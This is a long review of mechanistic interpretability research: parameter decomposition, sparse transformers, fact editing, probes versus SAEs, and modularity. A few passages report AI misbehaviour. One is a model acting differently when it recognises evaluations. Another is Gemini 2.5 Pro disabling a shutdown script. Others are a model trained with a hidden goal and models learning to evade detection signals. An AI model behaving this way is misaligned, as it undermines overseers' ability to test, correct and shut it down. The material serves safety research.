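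They reject transcoders for a different reason. A transcoder has many more units than the layer it imitates, and often a different nonlinearity, so it can compute functions that the layer could not. Even if its outputs match the layer's, we can't infer from it what the layer's weights do. As a result, we don't know which weights to edit to change a behaviour, and it is hard to predict what the model will do on a different kind of text. Replacing "Texas" with "California" shows that a feature affects the answer, but not which weights produced the feature.

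Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts that add up to the original weights. Any selection of these parts is also a set of weights for the same architecture, so an explanation built from them can't include a computation the architecture can't perform.

### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

A rank-one matrix has the form u vᵀ. It reads one number from its input, v · x, and writes the vector u multiplied by that number. With v = (1, 0), u = (0, 2) and x = (3, 5), it reads 3 and writes (0, 6). Bushnaq and colleagues express each weight matrix as a sum of such pieces and a remainder:

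W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

A decomposition can have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms that work on features in superposition. Any matrix has many decompositions of this form, so the training procedure has to select one.

1. A second network takes the model's activations and estimates the causal importance g_c of each piece at each token position. A value of 0 means that removing the piece should not affect the model's final output, and 1 means that the piece has to stay.
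2. The method multiplies each piece by a mask m_c, which can take any value between g_c and 1. The new matrix is W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ. The remainder always counts as unimportant, so m_Δ can be anything from 0 to 1.
3. The model runs with the new matrices, and training penalises any difference between its predictions and the original ones. The method draws some masks at random. It finds others by an adversarial search for the masks that do the most damage.

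Bushnaq and colleagues want the result to have four properties.

| Property | Meaning | How training encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-faithful | the parts add up to the original weights | the remainder fills any gap, and a penalty keeps it small |
| Minimal | few pieces matter on any one input | a penalty on causal importance |
| Mechanistically faithful | the important pieces are sufficient, whichever others are also present | random and adversarial masks |
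| Simple | each piece does as little as possible | pieces have rank one, and a penalty discourages frequent use |

The last penalty is there because even a rank-one piece can do two unrelated jobs, for example one when v · x is positive and another when it is negative. If a piece is fully important at n token positions in a batch, its penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). This expression is about 666 for one piece that matters at 100 positions, but totals about 567 for two pieces that matter at 50 positions each, so training favours splitting the piece in two.

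### Why it is not enough to remove two pieces together

Suppose piece A adds 2 to the logit of "her" on some sentence and piece B subtracts 2. With masks m_A and m_B, together they contribute 2m_A − 2m_B.

| m_A | m_B | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

A and B cancel each other, so removing either one alone changes the prediction, but removing both does not. A test that only removes both would make them seem unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the prediction. Under this rule, A and B both have an importance of 1.

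Random masks can miss such cases in a large model. With 100 pairs like this one, independent random masks typically change the logit by about 8, while an adversarial mask that keeps every A and removes every B changes it by 200.

The strict rule also excludes explanations that merely memorise the data. Without it, one could create a separate component for every training text, with weights chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text. Keeping only the "important" component would then work perfectly, even though the components would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. Such a decomposition fails when the masks also switch on other components. If a decomposition passes the test, the components that explain one text can be combined with those that explain another, and the combined set still works on both. Researchers could then build a general account of the model from explanations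 of single texts.

The adversary is the main addition to two earlier methods. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, introduced components that are vectors in the space of all the model's parameters, so each one takes as much memory as the whole model. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, used rank-one pieces of individual matrices and tested them with random masks. Most tests of both methods used toy models. Other researchers applied the stochastic method to a single layer of GPT-2 small, but Bushnaq and colleagues say that no one who applied the method had measured how well its pieces withstood adversarial masks.

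### Results on a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method on a model with 67 million parameters, which they trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. On average, 205 pieces were important at a given token position.

| Weights in use | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
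|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss. With only its important pieces, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of training. In an earlier study that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, the figure was only 10%, so 12% is better than it may seem. The comparison is rough because it assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well.

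The adversarial results are less encouraging. Bushnaq and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far the model's predictions moved. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore completely change the output, so the decomposition only partly meets the standard that distinguishes it from its predecessors. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can also add up harmless interference from unrelated parts of the network. They do think much more robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much is enough.

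They also compared their pieces with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active units, their pieces increased the loss less under all three ways of counting units. However, they had trained their pieces to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they trained both for the same objectives, their pieces no longer had a clear advantage, although the pieces did better when the training and test objectives differed.

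The evidence on feature splitting is stronger. When the decomposition was repeated with half, twice and four times as many available pieces, the number in use stayed about the same, but larger transcoders split their features into narrower ones. A stable number is what we would expect if the pieces reflected something about the model rather than the size of the dictionary.

A case study shows how much the strict test can change an explanation. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found that removing everything except six pieces raised this to 0.895. Some of the six carry gender information from "princess", and the others respond to the verb. But an adversary controlling the other pieces could reduce the probability to less than 0.0005. When they searched for a circuit that could withstand the adversary, they needed 150 pieces, and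 the probability could still fall to 0.443.

They argue that many published circuits probably have the same weakness, since researchers usually remove everything outside the circuit at once. The six pieces are still informative, because they also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". The pieces show one way to produce the answer, but not how the model keeps other parts of the network from changing it.

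### One piece across several heads

Software stores the query matrices of all heads in a layer as one large matrix. In this model, each layer has six heads with 128 dimensions each, so the vector u of a query piece has 768 entries, 128 for each head. One piece can therefore contribute to the queries of all six heads. If we ignore the adjustment for distance between tokens, the attention score in head h is

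s_ij = Σ_c Σ_c′ (v_c · x_i)(u_c,h · u_c′,h)(v_c′ · x_j)

where c runs over the query pieces, c′ runs over the key pieces, and u_c,h is the part of u_c that belongs to head h. Each pair of pieces thus makes a separate contribution to the score in every head.

In the second of the four layers, one query piece and one key piece are important at nearly every position, and together they direct attention to recent tokens. Their weights are largest in a head that places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but are also substantial in others. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution from the scores, attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head where it had been moderate or strong. This is better evidence that several heads share the behavior than the spread of the weights is, because pieces span all the heads by default. The same query piece also works with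 a key piece for punctuation, and that pair makes different heads attend to sentence and clause boundaries at different distances.

Some computations are less widely shared. For example, a pair of pieces that detects phrases such as "it is" acts mainly in one head and weakly in a second.

These results don't fully settle the dispute about attention superposition. The strongest previous-token head is recognisable on its own, so its behaviour doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' criterion of making sense only across several heads. But studying each head separately would yield several mechanisms for attending to recent tokens, while the decomposition yields one.

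### Editing a single piece

If a piece reads one direction and writes another, we should be able to change what it does by replacing the direction it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a piece that is important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction with one that strongly promotes the letter "o". The aim was to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face without changing what it predicts after colons in ordinary text.

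The edit raised the probability of "o" in the intended places but also had some effect elsewhere. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained small low-rank additions to the same matrix, a standard way to adapt a model. With only 10 training examples, these additions disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but the rest of the dataset more. With 947 examples, they disturbed both less. The manual edit is thus most promising when good training examples are scarce. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they picked an easy case, because the model had several pieces devoted to emoticons.

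### A test on larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied the adversarial method to one weight matrix in each of three larger models. To measure interpretability, the paper showed a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one from a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing gives a score of 0.2.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
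|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder, treated as a weight decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The adversarial method was no better than chance on the two larger models. Ignoring pieces with low importance, which had helped Bushnaq and colleagues in a similar test, didn't change this. Cao and colleagues also removed the pieces with the strongest effect on a chosen feature and measured how much that feature changed compared with other features. The adversarial method's pieces did no better than randomly selected ones.

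Cao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they decomposed only one matrix per model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all their model's matrices together. The adversarial method also has many settings to adjust, so a poor result may reflect poor tuning. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that the method works on large models in its present form.

Cao and colleagues' method learns features of the residual stream and weight pieces at the same time. Each active feature switches on a corresponding piece, and the active pieces together must reproduce the weight matrix's output. The pieces therefore don't have to be learned from their effect on the model's final output, many layers later. But Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that inactive pieces can be removed in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. If Bushnaq and colleagues'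 argument is right, this removes the main protection against pieces that merely memorise the data.

The good results for transcoders also weaken the objection to their functional form. In Cao and colleagues' notation, the pieces reproduce the matrix's output as

ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

Without bias terms, a transcoder feature has the activation ReLU(v_c · x). If g_c is 1 when v_c · x is positive and 0 otherwise, the two formulas are the same. A transcoder for a single weight matrix can therefore count as a weight decomposition. The objection still applies to transcoders that replace a whole MLP layer, since they must also approximate its nonlinearity.

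Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and returned to the sentence about Mary and John. In one of the S-Inhibition heads, they found a query piece and a key piece that together direct its attention to the repeated name. Removing both pieces from the weights substantially reduced this attention. But in an induction head, they found a piece for "token after a name" rather than "token after John", so some pieces are still broader than the mechanism they are supposed to isolate.

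### Training a model with few weights

An alternative to decomposing an ordinary model's weights is to train a model whose weights are easier to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by setting all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many coordinates. Sparse weights also give the coordinates a meaning they lack in an ordinary model, because rotating the residual stream would generally make many of the zero weights nonzero.

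The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else set to its average activation. A circuit consists of neurons and individual coordinates, connected by single nonzero weights. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with a similar loss on code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

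The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in an early MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections in total, 9 of which the task uses. Gao and colleagues therefore hope researchers could find such circuits without choosing a task first.

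Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the previous tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this explanation is right, the model should fail on long nested lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The model did fail on them, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

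*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of the ordinary models used for comparison.

According to Gao and colleagues, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Wider models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The circuits also become less tidy on harder tasks, where concepts are still spread over several nodes that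 also have other functions.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewards good predictions when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

One experiment changed a coordinate for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark when the string had opened with a double one. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

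These experiments show that the bridge can find a direction that the ordinary model uses, but not that the ordinary model computes it with the same circuit as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the sparse model's coordinates. The sparse model is a replacement with its own weights, so Bushnaq and colleagues' objection to transcoders applies here too. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as text involving deception or refusal, which would take less compute but would not answer this objection.

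### Are there true components to find?

Parameter decomposition uses the real weights, but how it divides them depends on data, because training tests whether a piece matters only on the texts used. If a mechanism never affects the output on those texts, nothing in the training favours giving it a piece of its own. Its weights must still appear somewhere in the sum, but they could be in the remainder or scattered over other pieces. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for rare behaviour, and it weakens the hope of predicting how a model will act on unfamiliar text.

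The method also has no principled measure of what makes a piece simple. Bushnaq and colleagues rely on low rank and infrequent use as proxies, and say they have no reason to think these are the best choices. A list of important pieces also doesn't explain how the pieces interact when they pass through a nonlinearity. Their graphs estimate how strongly one piece influences another on a particular text, but they don't contain enough information to compute the model's output.

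In toy models with known mechanisms, researchers can check whether parameter decomposition finds the right ones. They can't check this in a real language model, because its mechanisms aren't known, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that whether it has true mechanisms at all is a philosophical question. The number of pieces stays steady across dictionary sizes, which is some evidence that true mechanisms exist, at least in small models. But Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that larger models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

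## The view that the target depends on the purpose

If large models have no single set of true components, there may be no single best unit to study either. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues find that every kind of unit has strengths and weaknesses, and conclude that the best choice depends on the researcher's goal. They first released the survey in 2024, revised it in 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026.

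One of their examples is a model that refuses a user's request, perhaps because it recognised the request as toxic or because it reacted to the mention of a particular demographic group. A researcher might want to find where in the model the refusal arises, test whether the model represents toxicity, or look for an explanation without starting from a hypothesis. Mueller and colleagues recommend different units for each goal.

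### Three goals and the units that suit them

Researchers who want to locate a behaviour may only need to study whole layers, heads or neurons. To locate refusal, for example, they can list all of these parts, patch each one with its value from a request the model accepted, and check whether the model still refuses. This shows where the relevant information is, but not how the model uses it.

To test a stated hypothesis, Mueller and colleagues recommend a learned subspace with several dimensions. The researcher collects pairs of requests that differ only in toxicity. An optimiser then searches for a subspace where swapping the contents between the two requests has the effect the hypothesis predicts. Distributed alignment search is the best-known method of this kind. The concept may be spread over many neurons, so testing neurons one at a time could miss it. However, the optimiser can in theory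 learn a concept that the model doesn't have.

This approach also depends on a good guess. Mueller and colleagues cite research on a transformer trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that it tracked black and white pieces. Later work found that it tracks "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", so its representation of the board switches every turn. Researchers would not have arrived at the second hypothesis just by testing the first and seeing it fail.

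Some researchers who hold this view suggest starting with fine-grained learned directions, such as SAE features, when there is a behaviour to explain but no hypothesis about it. These directions can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. But a person or a language model has to describe each feature, and the descriptions are often inaccurate. They may cover texts that don't activate the feature and omit texts that do. Researchers may also have to learn the directions again after fine-tuning the model.

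Four criteria underlie these recommendations. A good explanation uses few parts (sparsity), holds for a wide range of data (generality), covers only the behaviour in question (selectivity) and is faithful to the original model. Coarse units tend to do better on generality, and fine-grained units on sparsity and selectivity. If the goal is an explanation, people must also be able to understand the units. This matters less for testing a hypothesis, because the researcher has already supplied their meaning. For editing, the success of the edit matters most, although retraining every parameter could also succeed and might damage other abilities.

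Researchers rarely measure selectivity. According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers assume that a small and faithful set of units will also be selective, but nobody has adequately verified this.

### How software influences the choice

Researchers sometimes choose a unit for convenience rather than for a scientific reason. Mueller and colleagues point out that software libraries make some units much easier to study than others.

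| Library | Units it makes easy to study |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens | heads, neurons and layers, through the same interface for every model |
| NeuroX | neurons |
| pyvene | learned subspaces with several dimensions |
| NNsight, Baukit | any unit, through direct access to the model's code |

NNsight and Baukit are flexible, but code that uses them to intervene on heads in one model may need changes before it works on another, because developers name the parts of their models differently. TransformerLens removes this problem for heads and neurons, which gives researchers a practical reason to prefer studying those parts.

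Mueller and colleagues offer this as an observation and don't measure how strong the effect is. But if they are right, the number of papers about a unit is poor evidence of its merits. A researcher may study heads, for example, simply because the library they started with lists them.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Editing facts is a good test of the view because it seems obvious that we should edit a fact where the model stores it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a three-step method for locating facts in a model, and ROME, a method for changing them.

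1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and store its activations. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the stored activation at one layer and token position. If the probability recovers, that activation carried information about the fact.

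Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express the recovery as a fraction:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If restoring an activation raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5. In practice, researchers restore several adjacent layers together. Hase and colleagues restored five MLP layers at a time.

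ROME treats an MLP layer as a key-value memory and makes a rank-one change to its down-projection, so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The rewrite score measures success as a share of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. In GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on tracing effects averaged over many facts.

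But averages can hide differences between facts, so Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect with the rewrite score at nine layers for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many facts appeared to be outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a later method, MEMIT, make their edits. If location mattered, edits at layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing finds there. Instead, the correlation was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most other layers.

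| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Still, a fact doesn't have to be edited where it is stored, since edits evidently succeed elsewhere. Hase and colleagues got the same overall result with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

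One possible reason is that later layers read only the running sum in the residual stream, so an edited layer may outweigh the original fact without removing it.

Hase and colleagues then tried to bring the two tasks closer together. In one variant, they gave the model the noisy prompt and edited the model to produce the true answer, as causal tracing does by restoring activations. Tracing was now somewhat informative, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

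Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this result in a footnote to their 2024 paper, but they treat localisation and editing as a single goal. The result is a good reason to separate them, because causal tracing may correctly identify where information is and still be a poor guide to where to intervene.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their 2026 emoticon edit only with other changes to the same matrix. They didn't test whether that matrix was the best place to edit, so their result doesn't restore the connection. Mueller and colleagues also point to benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 that test edited models on examples unlike those used for the edit. These tests matter because an edit with a perfect rewrite score can still leave the model with inconsistent beliefs.

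### Detecting and steering a known concept

A researcher who wants to detect a known concept can train a probe on labelled texts. The simplest kind, logistic regression, computes

p = σ(w · r + b)

where r is the residual stream vector, σ is the sigmoid function, and the training procedure chooses the direction w and the number b. The alternative is to take an SAE that someone has already trained and find a feature that matches the concept.

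*AxBench* (2025) compares such methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2. Each concept has 144 training texts and about 72 texts for testing detection. To test steering, the benchmark uses ten instructions per concept and 14 steering strengths, with outputs of up to 128 tokens. Its main finding is that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

The choice of concepts doesn't easily explain the SAEs' poor results. *AxBench* took the concepts from the published descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, which is also where the SAEs came from, so each concept should have had a feature unless the descriptions were wrong.

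*Position* (2025) defends SAEs but reaches a similar conclusion about these tasks. It describes a detection experiment with Gemma 2 2B in which four simpler methods, including logistic regression and prompting, beat the SAE. It notes that SAEs learn to reconstruct activations, whereas a probe learns from labels to detect the same concept it is tested on.

Templeton and colleagues found the opposite for steering, perhaps because they had only a handful of labelled examples, while *AxBench* has 144 training examples per concept.

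Anthropic found a simple direction useful when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, reports that SAEs did not beat the steering vector in this case.

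Because probes built from a few SAE features are easier to interpret, the team had also expected them to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of text. This was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at making models unlearn information.

However, according to the essay, SAEs helped researchers make several discoveries that a probe for a known concept could not have made: models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, one model had a hidden goal, and models plan ahead. *Position* also recommends SAEs for tasks that involve discovering unknown concepts, such as generating hypotheses. This is the best evidence that the purpose matters, because the same tool does well at discovery and badly at detecting known concepts.

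These comparisons give less evidence about which kind of unit to study. A probe, a steering vector and an SAE feature can all be directions in the residual stream, and differ mainly in how researchers find them. Prompting doesn't use an internal unit. To learn whether heads or neurons would be better for steering, researchers would have to test them on the same concepts.

Mueller and colleagues cite a comparison by Marks and colleagues in which ablating SAE features removed concepts significantly more effectively than ablating neurons did. But those neurons were not specifically MLP neurons, so the result may not apply to MLP neurons.

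### Choosing by practical results

The Google DeepMind team drew a general argument from these experiences. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the team gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks in favour of work it can test on current models. The team argues that researchers should choose a proxy task, meaning a measurable task on today's models where success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal, and then use whatever method solves it.

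The team's own SAE research in 2024 is a cautionary example. The team measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Some designs improved this measure, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for SAEs to be useful for a particular purpose. The team says it learned far more from trying SAEs on practical tasks.

*A Pragmatic Vision* recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not have to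 choose whether to study heads, neurons or features.

On this view, convenience is a legitimate reason to choose a unit. According to the essay, cross-layer transcoders should be a standard tool for anyone who already has trained ones and can easily generate attribution graphs. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly propose judging interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside interpretability research.

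A practical task can still involve understanding the model. In one experiment that the essay recommends as an example to follow, researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. But good results on any task can be misleading. The team warns that a lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit plans to lie, and then miss strategic deception.

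### The reply from those who want a complete account

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse models, replied in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical fixes to changing a program's settings until it works again. If we don't know why a fix works, we can't tell when it will stop working. He expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so he values explanations that might apply to both. He also thinks a mechanistic account would help most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be concealing its aims.

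The goal of explaining a behaviour completely leads to different units than the goal of changing it. A steering vector can change a behaviour even if we know nothing about how the model produces it, but a complete explanation has to include every step. Gao therefore favours units that form small circuits. He contrasts the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small with circuits in sparse models that need only about half a dozen neurons and single attention-head dimensions. The sparse circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test, which set everything outside them to its average over all the training data instead of over sentences from the task.

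Gao concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models instead of explaining existing ones. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding that he and his colleagues can devise, which he sees as a reason to keep improving scores on weaker measures before moving to stronger ones.

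In a comment on his essay, one reader doubts that the goal is attainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. One practical obstacle the reader mentions is heads that compensate for missing ones, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues ran into a similar problem when an adversary that controlled the other pieces of the network made their six-piece explanation of "her" fail.

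Another commenter defends the ambitious goal because there may be a limit to what practical methods can achieve. If developers use an internal signal to catch bad behaviour and then train the model against that signal, the model may learn to behave badly without triggering it. Understanding the cause of the behaviour might let developers fix the problem directly.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, adds that practical benchmarks could displace research aimed at understanding. Benchmarks compare interpretability methods with methods that take fewer resources and don't look inside the model. Researchers would then keep the methods that improve the score, whether or not they explain anything. The Google DeepMind team says that ideally some of the field should continue basic research.

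### How far the purpose settles the choice

| Purpose | Usual unit | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a behaviour | layers, heads or neurons | researchers can list and test them all | shows where, but not how |
| Edit a fact | weights of an early-to-middle MLP layer | edits there usually succeed | tracing a fact doesn't identify the best layer |
| Test a hypothesis | learned subspace | can capture a concept spread over many neurons | needs a good guess and matched examples |
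| Explain without a hypothesis | SAE features | can reveal unexpected concepts | may be unfaithful or badly described |
| Detect or steer a known concept | direction learned from labelled examples | beats SAE features in recent tests | doesn't explain the computation |
| Account for the whole network | neurons and weights of a sparse model | gives small circuits | works only in small, specially trained models |

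When researchers have compared methods for the same purpose, this view gives an answer about what to study. For example, we have good reason to train a probe for a known concept and to use an SAE when we don't know what to look for. For other purposes, the question is still open and has to be answered separately for each one. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues themselves wrote that there was little evidence about which units work best for particular applications, and called for benchmarks that compare different kinds of units directly.

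In the published version, they support their advice on explaining behaviour with Marks and colleagues' finding that SAE features account for more of a behaviour with fewer units than neurons do. The purpose hasn't changed since then, but Arora and colleagues' results for MLP neurons have weakened the evidence for recommending SAE features.

The properties to look for depend on the purpose. Someone who edits a model needs to change one behaviour without disturbing others, while an auditor needs units that keep their meaning on unfamiliar text. But whether heads, neurons or learned directions have these properties does not depend on the purpose.

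## Do the parts of a transformer do separate jobs?

The separate parts of a transformer don't necessarily have separate jobs. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve the model's predictions, and it doesn't reward the model for keeping a function within one head or layer. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether the learned functions follow the architecture's divisions.

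Neuroscientists ask the same question about brain regions. Their strictest test is a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs function A but not function B, and damage to another region does the reverse. Both halves are needed, because if removing some heads ruins arithmetic but leaves grammar intact, arithmetic may simply be more fragile. Finding other heads whose removal ruins grammar but not arithmetic rules this out. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) point out in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that researchers usually measure selectivity instead, meaning whether a unit responds more to one function than to another. Selectivity is easier to measure, but shows only a correlation.

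### Heads that two tasks share

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether heads do the same job in different tasks. It compared the indirect-object task with one that lists coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. In both tasks, the model has to choose one of several words in the text and copy it.

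In GPT-2 medium, the circuits for the indirect-object task and the colour task shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%, when each circuit consisted of the most important 2% of heads for its task. The same mover heads copied the answer in both tasks. The main difference was how the model selected the word to copy. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads kept the mover heads from attending to the repeated name. In the colour task, other heads directed the mover heads towards the object in the question.

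The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they attended to all the colours, and the model answered only 49.6% of the questions correctly. A negative mover head lowers the scores of the words it attends to. When Merullo and colleagues forced one such head and three inhibition heads to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The higher accuracy is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers used their knowledge of which colours were wrong when they changed the heads. Changing only the negative mover head raised accuracy to 78.1%. The effect on later heads is more informative. When the researchers changed the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the correct answer on average. The inhibition and mover heads therefore interact in the same way in two quite different kinds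 of text.

These tasks are similar, though, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap. They also note that a published circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 small shares almost no heads with the indirect-object circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews later studies and warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting. Where heads are reused, they may specialize in an operation, such as copying, rather than a task, so removing a mover head that two tasks share could damage both.

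### Groups of neurons for different kinds of reasoning

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for divisions between broader abilities. They ran 46 tasks on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of MLP neurons most important for each task. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

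They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with values from an altered version of the problem and measured accuracy on the other tasks.

| Source of the neurons | Accuracy lost on tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

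This is good evidence of double dissociation in large models, although the effect for social reasoning is fairly small. Shared vocabulary within a domain could explain some of the overlap, but probably not the whole result, because GPT-2, which couldn't solve the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else.

The groups of neurons don't follow the architecture's larger divisions. Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. The 12.9% overlap also means that even two language tasks mostly depend on different neurons, so no single set of neurons handles all language tasks.

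Saha and colleagues argue that functions can be separate even if no neuron is specialised. Suppose one neuron's activation is a + b and another's is a − b, where a and b belong to different functions. Both neurons serve both functions, but half their sum is a and half their difference is b. Saha and colleagues look for such divisions by transforming a representation h into z = Qh and assigning separate blocks of z to the two functions. They compare three kinds of Q: one that only reorders the coordinates, one that can rotate them, and one that can be any invertible matrix within certain limits.

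They tested this by ablation in small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. In networks with the tanh nonlinearity, groups of neurons scored 0.00 on their index of double dissociation, compared with 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 with a general invertible matrix. In networks with the softplus nonlinearity, groups of neurons already scored 0.59.

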